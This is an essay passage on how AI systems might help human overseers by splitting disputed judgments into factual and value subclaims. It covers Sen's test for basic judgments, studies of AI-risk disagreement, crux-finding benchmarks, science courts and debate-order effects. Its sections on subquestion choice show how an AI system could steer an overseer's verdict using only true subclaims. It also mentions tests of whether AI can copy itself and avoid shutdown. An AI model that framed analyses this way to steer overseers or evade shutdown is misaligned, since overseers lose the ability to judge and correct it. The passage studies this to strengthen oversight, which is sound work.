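The economist Amartya Sen proposed a test, which Ayer and Stevenson did not, for whether a particular judgment would change with the facts. In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgements* (1967), he called a value judgment *non-basic* for a person if some change in the facts would make that person give it up, and *basic* if no conceivable change would. The test uses imaginary cases. An overseer who says that the city should not lower the speed limit can consider whether this would still be right if lowering it prevented fifty deaths a year, or if it added only ten seconds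 to a typical trip. If the answer is no in even one case, the judgment is non-basic.

The test can show that some value judgments are non-basic, but Sen concluded that people can never demonstrate that one is basic. An overseer may hold to a judgment through a hundred imaginary cases and abandon it in the next. For example, someone may believe that adults should be free to choose how fast they drive, however many drivers die. That belief looks basic, but the person may give it up when asked about the danger to children on the pavement.

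Nobody can prove that a dispute has come down to values alone. An AI system can report that it has found no fact that would change an overseer's verdict, but it cannot show that none exists. The part of a dispute attributed to values is therefore provisional, and somebody must decide when to stop looking for facts that might shrink it.

A non-basic judgment may stay the same whatever researchers discover, because Sen's test covers all conceivable facts, while an overseer has to decide on the actual ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the lower limit would add two million hours a year to travel times. One overseer would accept the delay to prevent at least 5 deaths, and another only to prevent at least 20. Both judgments are non-basic, because each overseer would change their verdict at some number of deaths prevented. If good studies show that the limit would prevent 10 deaths, the overseers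 can agree on that number and still reach opposite verdicts. Their verdicts would match only if the true number were below 5 or at least 20.

Two people's judgments can therefore both be non-basic without their disagreement being factual. Whether it is factual depends on where each person's threshold lies and whether the plausible range of facts extends beyond both. An overseer who wants to know if more research is worthwhile should ask about cases that might occur, as well as extreme cases that reveal what someone would accept in principle.

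### Where arguments about AI risk conflict

The philosophers' accounts leave open how often people who disagree hold conflicting beliefs. Koçak and colleagues measured this by applying their five premise types to 491 of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately split each summary into conclusions and premises labelled by type, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. This produced 1,943 conclusions, most with four to seven premises.

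The researchers next paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about three subjects: human extinction, jobs, and human relationships. The pairs included speakers who had never argued with each other. For each pair, the models went through three steps:

1. They judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If so, they dropped the pair.
2. They looked for premises, or combinations of premises, that made incompatible claims about the same thing, and labelled each conflict by type.
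3. They separated *root* disagreements from derivative ones. A derivative disagreement would disappear if the speakers resolved some other disagreement in the pair.

The third step resembles Stevenson's question about what disagreement would remain if people agreed on something else, but language models answer it on the speakers' behalf.

Many apparent opponents reached compatible conclusions. The models classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs about extinction, but only 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about relationships. One person could accept both an optimist's claim that AI companions ease loneliness and a pessimist's claim that human company is better. Before anyone checks facts or weighs values, it is therefore worth establishing whether two people are answering the same question.

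Where the conclusions did conflict, the root disagreements divided as follows:

| Debate | Current facts | Forecasts | Causal beliefs | Evaluations and definitions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extinction | 19.0% | 25.7% | 40.1% | 15.2% |
| Jobs | 7.5% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 6.9% |
| Relationships | 6.9% | 10.7% | 42.3% | 40.1% |

The last column is 100% minus the other three. Evaluations alone accounted for 11.1% of the roots in the extinction debate and 6.7% in the jobs debate. Forecasts and causal beliefs dominated both. Evaluations and definitions were much more common in the relationships debate, although causal beliefs were still the largest single type there. Within each debate, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premises, rather than one side arguing mainly from values and the other from evidence.

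Most of the root disagreements were not about values, which seems to support the hope behind splitting, but few were about current facts either. Excluding evaluations and definitions, current facts made up about 22% of the remaining roots for extinction, 8% for jobs and 12% for relationships. The rest were forecasts and causal claims, which are harder to check than records. An AI system that perfectly checked every claim about the present would therefore leave most of these disagreements in place.

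Between a third and two fifths of the premises in the conflicting arguments were about current facts, but these premises seldom contradicted each other. This may be because people on each side choose true facts that support their case and ignore the other side's. In the jobs debate, optimists point out that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace those they destroyed. A pessimist can accept that history and still think AI will be different because it can do cognitive work, so historical employment records cannot settle whether the pattern will continue.

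The city in the speed-limit example could run a trial on a few streets, which would replace part of a forecast with a measurement. A forecast of human extinction can't be tested on a small scale. An overseer who knows what share of a disagreement is not about values therefore still knows little about how much of it they could resolve in time to make a decision.

### Three pairs of speakers

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether people can keep advanced AI under control. One source of their disagreement is a forecast about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that question would also resolve four of their other conflicts. Another source is a causal question about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

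The models classed a third root as a matter of current fact. LeCun relies on the history of countermeasures to new technology, whereas Yampolskiy says that an existential risk offers no second chance. They disagree about whether that history applies to disasters from which nobody can recover. A historian could confirm that countermeasures followed earlier inventions, but those cases cannot show what happens when the first failure is irreversible. Some of the 19% that the models labelled as current fact in the extinction debate may therefore be as hard to check as a forecast.

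Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, and Andrew Huberman disagree in the opposite way. Kuyda argues that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness and that developers can improve the results by measuring them. Huberman accepts the measured reductions but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the good they are meant to capture. The models traced all of their conflicts to evaluations. Another study of loneliness scores would add evidence for a claim that Huberman already accepts.

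By Sen's standard, even this does not show that the disagreement is basic. Huberman might change his mind if people who used AI companions went on to make more human friends, and Kuyda might change hers if users gradually stopped seeing their existing friends. The models classified the premises the speakers gave, and neither speaker was asked about hypothetical cases.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio fall between these extremes. They agree that AI will eliminate jobs. Their disagreement comes partly from two causal questions, which are whether the gains will spread widely or go to a few, and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. The rest comes from two evaluative questions, which are whether the transition is desirable given the harm to social stability, and whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action.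 Overseers could be similarly divided over the advice to lower the speed limit. They might disagree about how much time bus passengers would lose and about whether a benefit to the whole city justifies that loss.

### What the percentages may miss

These results come from a single podcast, whose guests talk mainly about science and technology. Koçak and colleagues analysed only the reasons that speakers gave in public, which may not be the reasons they hold their views. The debate in which values seemed to matter most was also the smallest, with 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. In that debate, evaluations made up 33.4% of all conflicts, including derivative ones, compared with the 25.6% expected from how often speakers made evaluations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.8 to 20.6 percentage points, so chance could explain it.

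Some disagreements about values may also be labeled as something else. Several causal arguments about relationships assume an answer to what makes a relationship genuine. For example, the claim that AI companions cannot provide real connection because they lack an inner life depends on what the speaker means by "real", even though it looks like a claim about what produces connection.

A more general worry is that speakers left many evaluations unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues anticipated the objection that their method might mistake silence for agreement, and replied that the analysis includes these unstated values. That is a fair reply to the charge that the method ignores them, but it does not show that the models inferred them correctly.

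When a model fills a gap in an argument, several premises would often make the argument coherent. "Human extinction would be bad" completes almost any warning about AI, and almost nobody disputes it. A speaker's view of how much scientific progress to give up for a small reduction in risk is more contentious, but the argument may be coherent without it. If the models tended to supply the least controversial premise that worked, they would find less conflict over values than there is. The results do not show whether this happened. An AI system that lists the considerations behind an overseer's verdict could easily favor uncontroversial premises in the same way, since "deaths are bad" is much easier to infer than how many hours the overseer would trade off against one death.

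The subject matter probably also lowers the count of value disagreements. Guests were often discussing how dangerous AI is, which naturally leads people to talk about forecasts and causes. Their differences in values would be easier to see if they all had to say which benefits they would give up to reduce the danger. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to disputes over topics such as assisted dying or the treatment of animals, where people may agree much more about what would happen.

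### When opponents talk for two months

As a second defence, Koçak and colleagues cite an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. In the project's original report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people spent April and May 2023 discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and trying to find out why they disagreed. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

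The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to growing government and public attention to AI. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, which in this project were questions whose answers would arrive by 2030 and change somebody's estimate. A numerical example from the report shows how the researchers measured them. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%:

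0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The participant cannot predict which way the answer will move the estimate, but expects to learn something from it. By the researchers' measure, this crux gives about 5% as much information as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a crux at least this informative.

Finding a crux that would bring the groups together was harder. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

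The answers to other questions would change only one group's estimate. Both groups gave a 5% chance that most people who had thought carefully about aligning AI would agree by 2030 on a solution that should work in theory. If that happened, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic's would not change.

Answering some factual questions could even widen a disagreement. The researchers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Anyone who hopes to bring overseers closer to agreement by checking a fact first has to establish that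 they would draw the same conclusion from it.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that part of the disagreement went beyond facts about AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Each group's most informative crux was whether people who already shared its outlook would change their minds. The groups differed over what counts as good evidence, and this difference doesn't fit neatly under any of the five premise types. An AI system that weighs evidence for overseers has to adopt some standard for judging it, and one side may reject that standard.

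Koçak and colleagues see the project as independent support for their finding that causal beliefs and forecasts, rather than moral conflict, drive disagreement about AI risk. The two studies agree on the importance of forecasts, but the project was a weak test for hidden disagreements about values. The participants had two months in which such disagreements could have come up, but their task was to estimate a probability, and two people can give the same estimate while differing completely about how much risk is acceptable.

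People can also disagree about the facts but agree about policy. One sceptic remarked that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A concerned participant might agree with this sceptic about policy, even though two months of discussion had not brought the two groups' estimates together.

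## Who chooses the subquestions, and what that choice decides

Splitting a judgment into subclaims helps only if the list includes the overseer's cruxes, the subquestions whose answers would change the verdict. In a decision about lowering a speed limit, compliance is a crux for an overseer who doubts that drivers will slow down, but not for one who objects to the added travel time. If the list leaves out a crux, an AI system can check every subclaim correctly and still lead the overseer to a confident verdict that the missing answer would have overturned. Checking can't correct this because it covers only the subquestions already chosen.

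The participants in the AI-risk project spent two months looking for cruxes, with modest success. An overseer who judges many answers a day would have to leave the search to an AI system.

### Asking a model for its cruxes

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can foresee what their conclusions will depend on. They used forecasts, because two forecasts of the same event are easy to compare. Models forecast 59 games in the US college basketball tournament and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. One of the events was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. Each game received nine separate forecasts and each event about thirty. The researchers counted a question as a crux if the forecasts took different sides on it and a different answer could have changed their conclusions. They looked for cruxes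 in three ways:

- **In advance.** A model named the questions on which it expected forecasts to disagree, before seeing any of them.
- **From one forecast.** A model read a single finished forecast and picked out its cruxes.
- **From many forecasts.** A model compared finished forecasts two at a time and wrote down the factual questions on which each pair took opposite sides.

The researchers used the list made by comparing many forecasts as the standard, since that method starts from disagreements that really occurred. To score another list against it, they took up to 25 questions from each, pooled them, and grouped questions that the same evidence would settle. The overlap is the share of groups that contain questions from both lists. Some overlap would arise by chance, so they also shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from and measured the overlap again.

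| List compared with the many-forecast list | Overlap | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named in advance, basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Named in advance, Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| From one forecast, basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| From one forecast, Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes that models generated in advance matched the real ones less often than they would in a random shuffle. This can happen because questions from the same list tend to resemble each other, so two lists on different subjects hardly mix. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, a model generated the question of whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed on matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game. Generating cruxes after reading one finished forecast worked better, but in basketball it still missed most of the cruxes found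 across all nine forecasts.

Vague wording explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific questions, the gap between the basketball overlap and its shuffled baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 percentage points, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Missing information may explain some of the Metaculus result, because the model that named cruxes there had not seen the news the forecasters found, but in basketball it still did poorly after reading the same scouting reports as the forecasters.

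The direction of the result is solid, since it held in 55 of the 59 games and across four families of models. Its practical importance is less clear, because every crux counted equally and the missed ones may have been minor. The basketball test also relied mainly on a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. Another model decided which questions matched, and the researchers chose its instructions using a sample with only three matching pairs across the two lists. They therefore could not measure how accurately it matched questions across lists, and the overlap depends on that accuracy.

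A second test, Dai, Piao and colleagues' *CruxBench* (2026), measured how informative a model's chosen subquestions are. Eight models each received 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events, along with recent news articles. For each question, a model proposed one yes-or-no subquestion that events should settle within a 30-day window. The researchers then checked how far the betting price moved when the answer arrived. Their measure is the *value of information*, the amount by which learning the answer should reduce uncertainty about the main question:

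VOI = *H*(*p*) − *q* × *H*(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*) × *H*(*p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability of the main event before the subquestion is answered, *q* is the probability that the answer is yes, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the main event after a yes and after a no. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 at complete certainty to 1 at a probability of 50%.

The best model scored 0.016 bits. Prices also move for other reasons, and measuring them at random moments gave a baseline of 0.007 bits. For a market at 50%, these scores correspond to moving the price to about 57% and 55%. Only the three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, beat the random baseline. Scores closely tracked general ability, so stronger models released since then probably do better. However, the method requires a main question that events will eventually settle, and no event will settle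 whether preventing a death is worth the added travel time.

In practice, an overseer should have an AI system answer a question many times and compare the answers, rather than ask it what matters. But comparison reveals only the points on which the answers differ. If thirty analyses of the speed limit all ignore bus passengers, comparing them will not reveal the omission. Nor will it reveal a value judgment that the model makes in the same way each time.

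Reber and colleagues' output would not show disagreements about values even if the answers did differ over them. They prompt a model for uncertain facts about the world when it names cruxes in advance, and for a question about "an objective, verifiable fact" when it compares forecasts. Restricting cruxes to facts makes sense for basketball. But suppose two analyses agreed on every effect of the speed limit and disagreed about what an hour is worth. A model that followed the prompt would have to report some factual question instead, or report nothing. An overseer who saw only its output might conclude that the dispute was entirely factual. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find the cruxes of reports and plans, which have no forecast probabilities to compare.

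### How a list of true subclaims can decide the verdict

The choice of what to ask can determine an answer even if nobody makes a factual error. Mills gives a medical example in *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy*. A patient tests positive for a rare disease, and the doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have it. That depends on how common the disease is among similar people, but the patient belongs to many groups, such as residents of the country, residents of one neighbourhood and staff of one hospital.

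Suppose the test detects 80% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If the doctor uses the national infection rate of 1%, a patient who tests positive has a 45% chance of having the disease. If the doctor uses the 20% rate among the hospital's staff, the chance is 95%. Both calculations are correct, and the doctor can't choose between the groups using statistics alone. Mills doesn't conclude that the choice is arbitrary, because a doctor who ignored the outbreak at the patient's workplace would be making an obvious mistake. The doctor and the patient also both want an accurate diagnosis, whereas people who argue about a speed limit may favour different lists of subquestions because they want different things.

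The speed-limit example, with invented numbers, can show how much an overseer's decision depends on the list of subquestions. The overseer will accept up to 250,000 hours of delay for each death prevented, and never changes that figure. An AI system compares the proposed limit of 30 km/h with the present limit of 50, taking the roads as they are now and counting deaths and travel time on the main roads during the first year. The lower limit would prevent 10 deaths and add 2 million hours of travel, or 200,000 hours per death prevented, so the overseer approves it.

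Each row below changes one feature of that analysis and leaves the others alone:

| Choice | What the new analysis includes | Hours per death prevented |
|---|---|---:|
| Options compared | A limit of 40 km/h, which prevents 7 deaths and adds 0.8 million hours. Going down to 30 prevents 3 more deaths and adds 1.2 million more hours. | 400,000 |
| Baseline | Pedestrian crossings that the council has approved but not built. They would prevent 4 of the same 10 deaths, which leaves 6 for the lower limit to prevent. | 333,000 |
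| Outcomes counted | Another 0.7 million hours that passengers spend waiting after missed bus connections. | 270,000 |
| People included | Residents of side streets, where drivers avoiding the main roads would kill 3 people. | 286,000 |
| Time span | The next 20 years. As more cars brake automatically, the limit prevents fewer deaths each year, 150 in all, and adds 40 million hours. | 267,000 |

Any one of these changes raises the figure above 250,000, so the overseer rejects the 30 km/h limit. In the first row, the overseer would choose 40 km/h instead. Every subclaim in every version is true, so an AI system that checked them would find nothing wrong. Someone who favoured the 30 km/h limit could reverse the verdict again by adding serious injuries to the outcomes.

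These choices are only partly evaluative. Whether the council will build the crossings is partly a forecast. Most people would call it an error to ignore deaths in the side streets, and an economist would always want to know about the 40 km/h option. But professional standards don't specify exactly where to stop. The list could also include noise, air quality, shops that lose passing trade, and visitors who drive through twice a year. Whoever ends the list is judging that everything left off it is too unimportant to affect the decision.

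An AI system could try to avoid this judgment by including everything. The overseer would then receive hundreds of entries and need a summary, and somebody would have to decide what went into it.

### The science court

American scientists and officials argued about a similar division of labour in the 1970s. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, had proposed an institution to settle the scientific part of public controversies. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) explains that Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed" decisions, which combine new science with political or moral questions. Kantrowitz thought government advisory committees handled these badly because their members often had fixed opinions and answered to nobody. The new institution, which journalists named the science court, would separate the scientific questions from the political ones, and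 the judges from the advocates.

A task force under President Gerald Ford revived the idea in 1976 and worked out a procedure. Experts on each side of a dispute would submit factual claims. A referee would find out which claims both sides accepted, and the experts would argue about the rest before a panel of scientists. The panel would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter then became president and had other priorities, and no full-scale trial took place.

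Like AI debate, the science court has opposing advocates and a judge who may know less than they do. Its critics called it naive and authoritarian. In Undark's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist considers it elitist and argues that people can't debate the science separately from how they will use it. Vice President Al Gore's 1993 review of the US government rejected the idea partly because defining the problem is often subjective and political.

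Kantrowitz replied to Gore in *The Separation of Facts and Values* (1995), arguing that officials who mix facts with values gain power because they can present a policy as the only one the facts allow. He conceded that choosing to separate the two is a value judgment, but insisted that people can separate them better if they try. He thus answered those who say that separation is hopeless, but not Gore's point about defining the problem, since the court could rule only on the questions it received.

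*The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) offers evidence that the sorting itself is feasible. Mazur, a sociologist who had served on the task force, refereed the opening stage of a science court on high-voltage power lines in New York State. Two scientists, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, had warned that the lines' electromagnetic fields might harm people living nearby, and four other experts disagreed. The two sides had argued for three years with almost no direct contact.

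Mazur's account of the exercise, written with Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, shows how the referee's work changed the claims. The critics of the lines first asserted that:

1. the fields can cause biological effects in people;
2. such effects are likely;
3. nobody can show that the likely effects are harmless.

The other experts objected that nobody could test these claims. To refute the first, for example, they would have to rule out every conceivable biological effect. Marino and Becker then wrote a more precise list, stating that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a particular type of line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measures for each, such as blood pressure and reaction time. One expert still found the list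 almost impossible to judge, but two others found it specific enough to disagree with. The exchange also corrected Marino and Becker's mistaken belief that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible.

Mazur concluded from this and other small trials that separating facts from policy was easy in practice. Mazur argued that a referee need only remove the obvious policy preferences on which the two sides differ and can leave in values that everyone shares, though philosophers may be right that no statement is wholly free of values. The most useful products were a list of facts that both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they still disputed. The available data could not settle the disputed facts, so Mazur eventually proposed doing without the judges.

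This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI systems to sort claims, since the experts were hostile and the referee had no power over them. But Mazur tested whether people could state a chosen question factually, not whether they had chosen the right questions. Only the critics of the lines drew up a list, and everything on it concerned health. Farmers also objected that utilities could force them to sell land, and other opponents feared that the lines would lead to more nuclear power stations. A finding that the fields were harmless would not have answered those objections, although it might have looked like a ruling in favour of the lines.

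The experts who supported the lines then refused to debate. Some feared that a public hearing would give their critics credibility. In Mazur's experience, the side winning the political fight was always reluctant to take part.

US regulators adopted a milder form of the same division. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that agencies distinguish *risk assessment*, which estimates how much harm a hazard causes, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. The council did not ask for separate organisations to do the two jobs, and it accepted that risk assessments contain policy judgments, such as how to use animal experiments to estimate the danger to people. This made the proposal easier to defend than a science court.

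Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, criticised the idea that experts can first settle the science and then hand it to policymakers. In *The Fifth Branch*, a 1990 book on scientific advisers in US regulation, she argued that the parties negotiate the border between science and policy. Both scientists and officials have a stake in how a question is labelled, because calling it scientific gives scientists authority over it and calling it policy gives officials that authority. In the speed-limit case, a traffic department that classed the choice of time span as technical would keep that choice away from the council. An AI system that sorts subquestions for an overseer also allocates authority over them.

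### The format of a debate

The rules of a discussion can influence which considerations prevail, even when everyone starts from the same description of the facts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and were chosen because the forum's users disagreed most about them. In one format, the models answered at the same time, read each other's answers and could then change their own. In the other, they took turns, so later speakers saw the earlier verdicts before giving their own.

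When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas and Claude in 28.2%. But when they took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed at once in nearly 90% of cases where Claude spoke first, while Claude agreed at once in only 40% of cases where GPT-4.1 spoke first.

Speaking order also affected the final verdicts when all three models took part. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, in more than 70% of cases the group cleared the person who had posted the dilemma. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Models that changed their verdicts often also adopted their opponent's values. For instance, Claude and Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal freedom.

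These were older models, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. The models were also cooperating to find the correct verdict, whereas in the debates Irving and colleagues proposed, they would compete to persuade a judge. The exact percentages may therefore mean little for current systems. But an overseer who received only the group's verdict would not know that another speaking order might have produced a different one.

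### Sharing out the choice

One remedy is to let each side propose subquestions, as the science court would have done. Unlike the power-line experts, AI debaters cannot refuse to take part, and a debater who wants to defeat the 30 km/h limit has a reason to mention deaths in the side streets. Competition is less likely to bring out considerations that help neither side. If the question is only whether to adopt the 30 km/h limit, a debater arguing for it gains nothing by bringing up a 40 km/h limit. A debater also has no reason to mention a group of people whose interests the judge doesn't care about.

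MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out further differences between a courtroom and a scientific dispute. Both sides of a scientific dispute may be completely wrong, whereas in many legal cases one side is right or the truth lies somewhere between the two. Courts also have an agreed standard of proof, while each observer of a scientific dispute can set a different one. Letting both sides choose the questions therefore doesn't settle how much evidence should be enough to answer them.

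Another remedy is to have several AI systems split the same question independently and compare the results. If every version leads the overseer to the same verdict, it doesn't matter which one the overseer uses. If the verdicts differ, the overseer can look for the entry that caused the difference, as in the table of speed-limit analyses.

It is hard to know how many versions are enough. In Reber and colleagues' basketball test, nine forecasts produced 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising. On Metaculus it seemed to level off at about five. Copies of one model are also likely to leave out the same things, so the versions should come from different models or from people with different interests. Even then, the overseer may have to choose between two reasonable analyses with opposite verdicts. That gives the overseer more to decide, but the choice is at least visible.

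The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch made a related proposal for environmental policy in 2015. They compared scientific advisers to mapmakers, who should chart several routes to a policy goal and describe the costs, side effects and uncertainties of each. Seeing where the routes lead may persuade people to change the goal. For the speed limit, the map would show 30, 40 and 50 km/h, perhaps with and without new crossings, so an AI system could no longer decide the matter by describing a single option. The adviser still has to choose which routes to draw, and complete maps quickly become unwieldy, since two settings for each of the five choices in the speed-limit table would produce 32 versions.

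A fourth remedy is to show how people with different values would judge the same argument. *TruthSplit*, a tool built by Stieger, Terberger and colleagues (2026), extracts a text's claims and premises and holds them fixed. A language model then judges the argument from up to three of six political outlooks (libertarian, religious-conservative, ecological social-democrat, populist-nationalist, communist and neo-reactionary). Each outlook has a profile that lists its values, their weights and its definitions of disputed words. For example, the libertarian profile defines "freedom" as the absence of coercion, while the social-democrat profile defines it as the ability to flourish. The tool sorts the resulting disagreements into those over values, definitions, assumptions and priorities.

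In a small evaluation, 52 people from various academic fields rated their understanding of these comparisons at 4.07 out of 5. Stieger and colleagues did not test whether the explanations were correct. Three philosophy students checked the profiles by rating what matters to each outlook, and their ratings correlated only moderately (0.33) with the tool's scores. All the participants described themselves as politically centrist, so nobody who holds one of the more radical outlooks checked whether its profile was fair.

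TruthSplit can show an overseer that a verdict depends on an outlook, but it takes its premises from the text it receives. If a report on the speed limit leaves out the side streets, all six outlooks start from the same incomplete account. The tool also generates concerns for each outlook, and these might include the omission. The designers chose the six outlooks, and users can add others. For the speed limit, a bus passenger's point of view might be more useful than a neo-reactionary's, but somebody would have to think of adding it.

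## Factual claims that contain a value judgment

Even with a complete list of subquestions, an AI system can present value judgments to the overseer as facts. Suppose it reports that a 30 km/h limit would make the city's main roads safe. To report this, it had to decide how little danger counts as "safe" and how much evidence is enough to make the claim. Both choices depend partly on values, and more careful checking cannot avoid them, because completing any check requires someone to make them.

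### Words that describe and evaluate

In 1985 the British philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *thick* for words that both describe and evaluate, in contrast to *thin* words such as "good" and "wrong". *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Väyrynen, 2016) gives "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples. A listener who hears that a prison guard did something wrong learns almost nothing about what the guard did, but one who hears that the guard was cruel can infer that a prisoner probably suffered and that the speaker condemns the guard's conduct.

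Splitting would be easy if every thick word divided into a description that an AI system could check and a verdict that it could leave to the overseer. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that thick words do divide this way. Väyrynen notes that Hare was already distinguishing primarily evaluative words from secondarily evaluative ones in the 1950s. Hare held that a speaker could use a word like "cruel" for its descriptive meaning alone, perhaps "causing deep suffering".

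The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied that this description of cruelty fits the wrong cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who sets out to make a gifted young person waste their talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Changing the description to "needless suffering" would exclude the surgeons, but then somebody must judge which suffering is needed.

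John McDowell made a more general case in 1981, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument. If "cruel" were a description plus disapproval, an outsider who did not share the disapproval could learn the description and use it to apply the word to new cases as others do. McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Acts called cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without at least understanding why people object to them.

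Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in 2009 that a thick concept can have separate descriptive and evaluative parts even if nobody can list the features it picks out. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that some feature of how it shares them out makes it good. The descriptive part specifies only the general kind of feature. People fill in the details by judging which features of that kind make a distribution good, so an outsider who makes no such judgments could not predict how they will use the word.

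This is a plausible answer to McDowell, but it doesn't help an AI checker much. Even if "just" has separate descriptive and evaluative parts, the checker cannot tell whether a distribution is just without deciding which features make distributions good. So when splitting an oversight question, whether someone can state the descriptive part precisely enough to check matters more than whether the parts are separable in principle.

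A language model might avoid the problem by learning from examples. After training on millions of sentences about cruelty, it can probably classify new cases as most people would. But its classifications would reflect how people use the word, and the overseer would still need to know which people, and whether to agree with them.

### Mixed claims

Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, leaves the dispute about thick concepts open and asks what scientists should do with claims that contain them. She calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it meets two conditions:

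1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgment. (A prudential judgment concerns what is good for a person.)

One example is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists mainly measure well-being as a balance of positive over negative emotions, as satisfaction with life, or as flourishing, which includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Each choice rules out some findings in advance. A constant complainer cannot count as doing well on a survey of life satisfaction, nor can a tortured artist on a measure of emotions.

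The obvious remedy is to state the value judgment as a condition. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists can judge how far something meets a standard without endorsing that standard. Alexandrova turns this into a method. A psychologist would replace the claim that happiness can impede well-being with the claim that *if* well-being means functioning well across many areas of life, happiness can impede it. The value judgment is now in the "if" clause, and the rest is a matter of evidence.

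Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". Adopting whatever the community means by well-being still requires a value judgment, because its members disagree and any way of resolving their disagreement is itself a value judgment. Scientists could report results for every definition, but philosophers and religious traditions have proposed far more than three. Leaving the choice to ethicists or elected officials is hard because such choices recur throughout a study, as when a researcher has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. It also wastes what researchers have learned. Psychologists who know how institutions affect orphans, for example, have good reason to think attachment matters to a child's well-being.

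The second objection is weaker for an AI system, which could easily repeat an analysis under fifty definitions, but somebody would still have to choose which results to show the overseer.

Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science but guard against two dangers: *imposition*, when researchers adopt a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, and *inattention*, when they don't notice they have adopted one. She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Her three rules are to unearth the value presuppositions in methods and measures, check whether they are invariant to disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. In a shorter summary, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that the field's legitimacy depends on making these judgments openly and inclusively, not on finding the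 one right account of well-being.

### "Safe" roads and "harmful" answers

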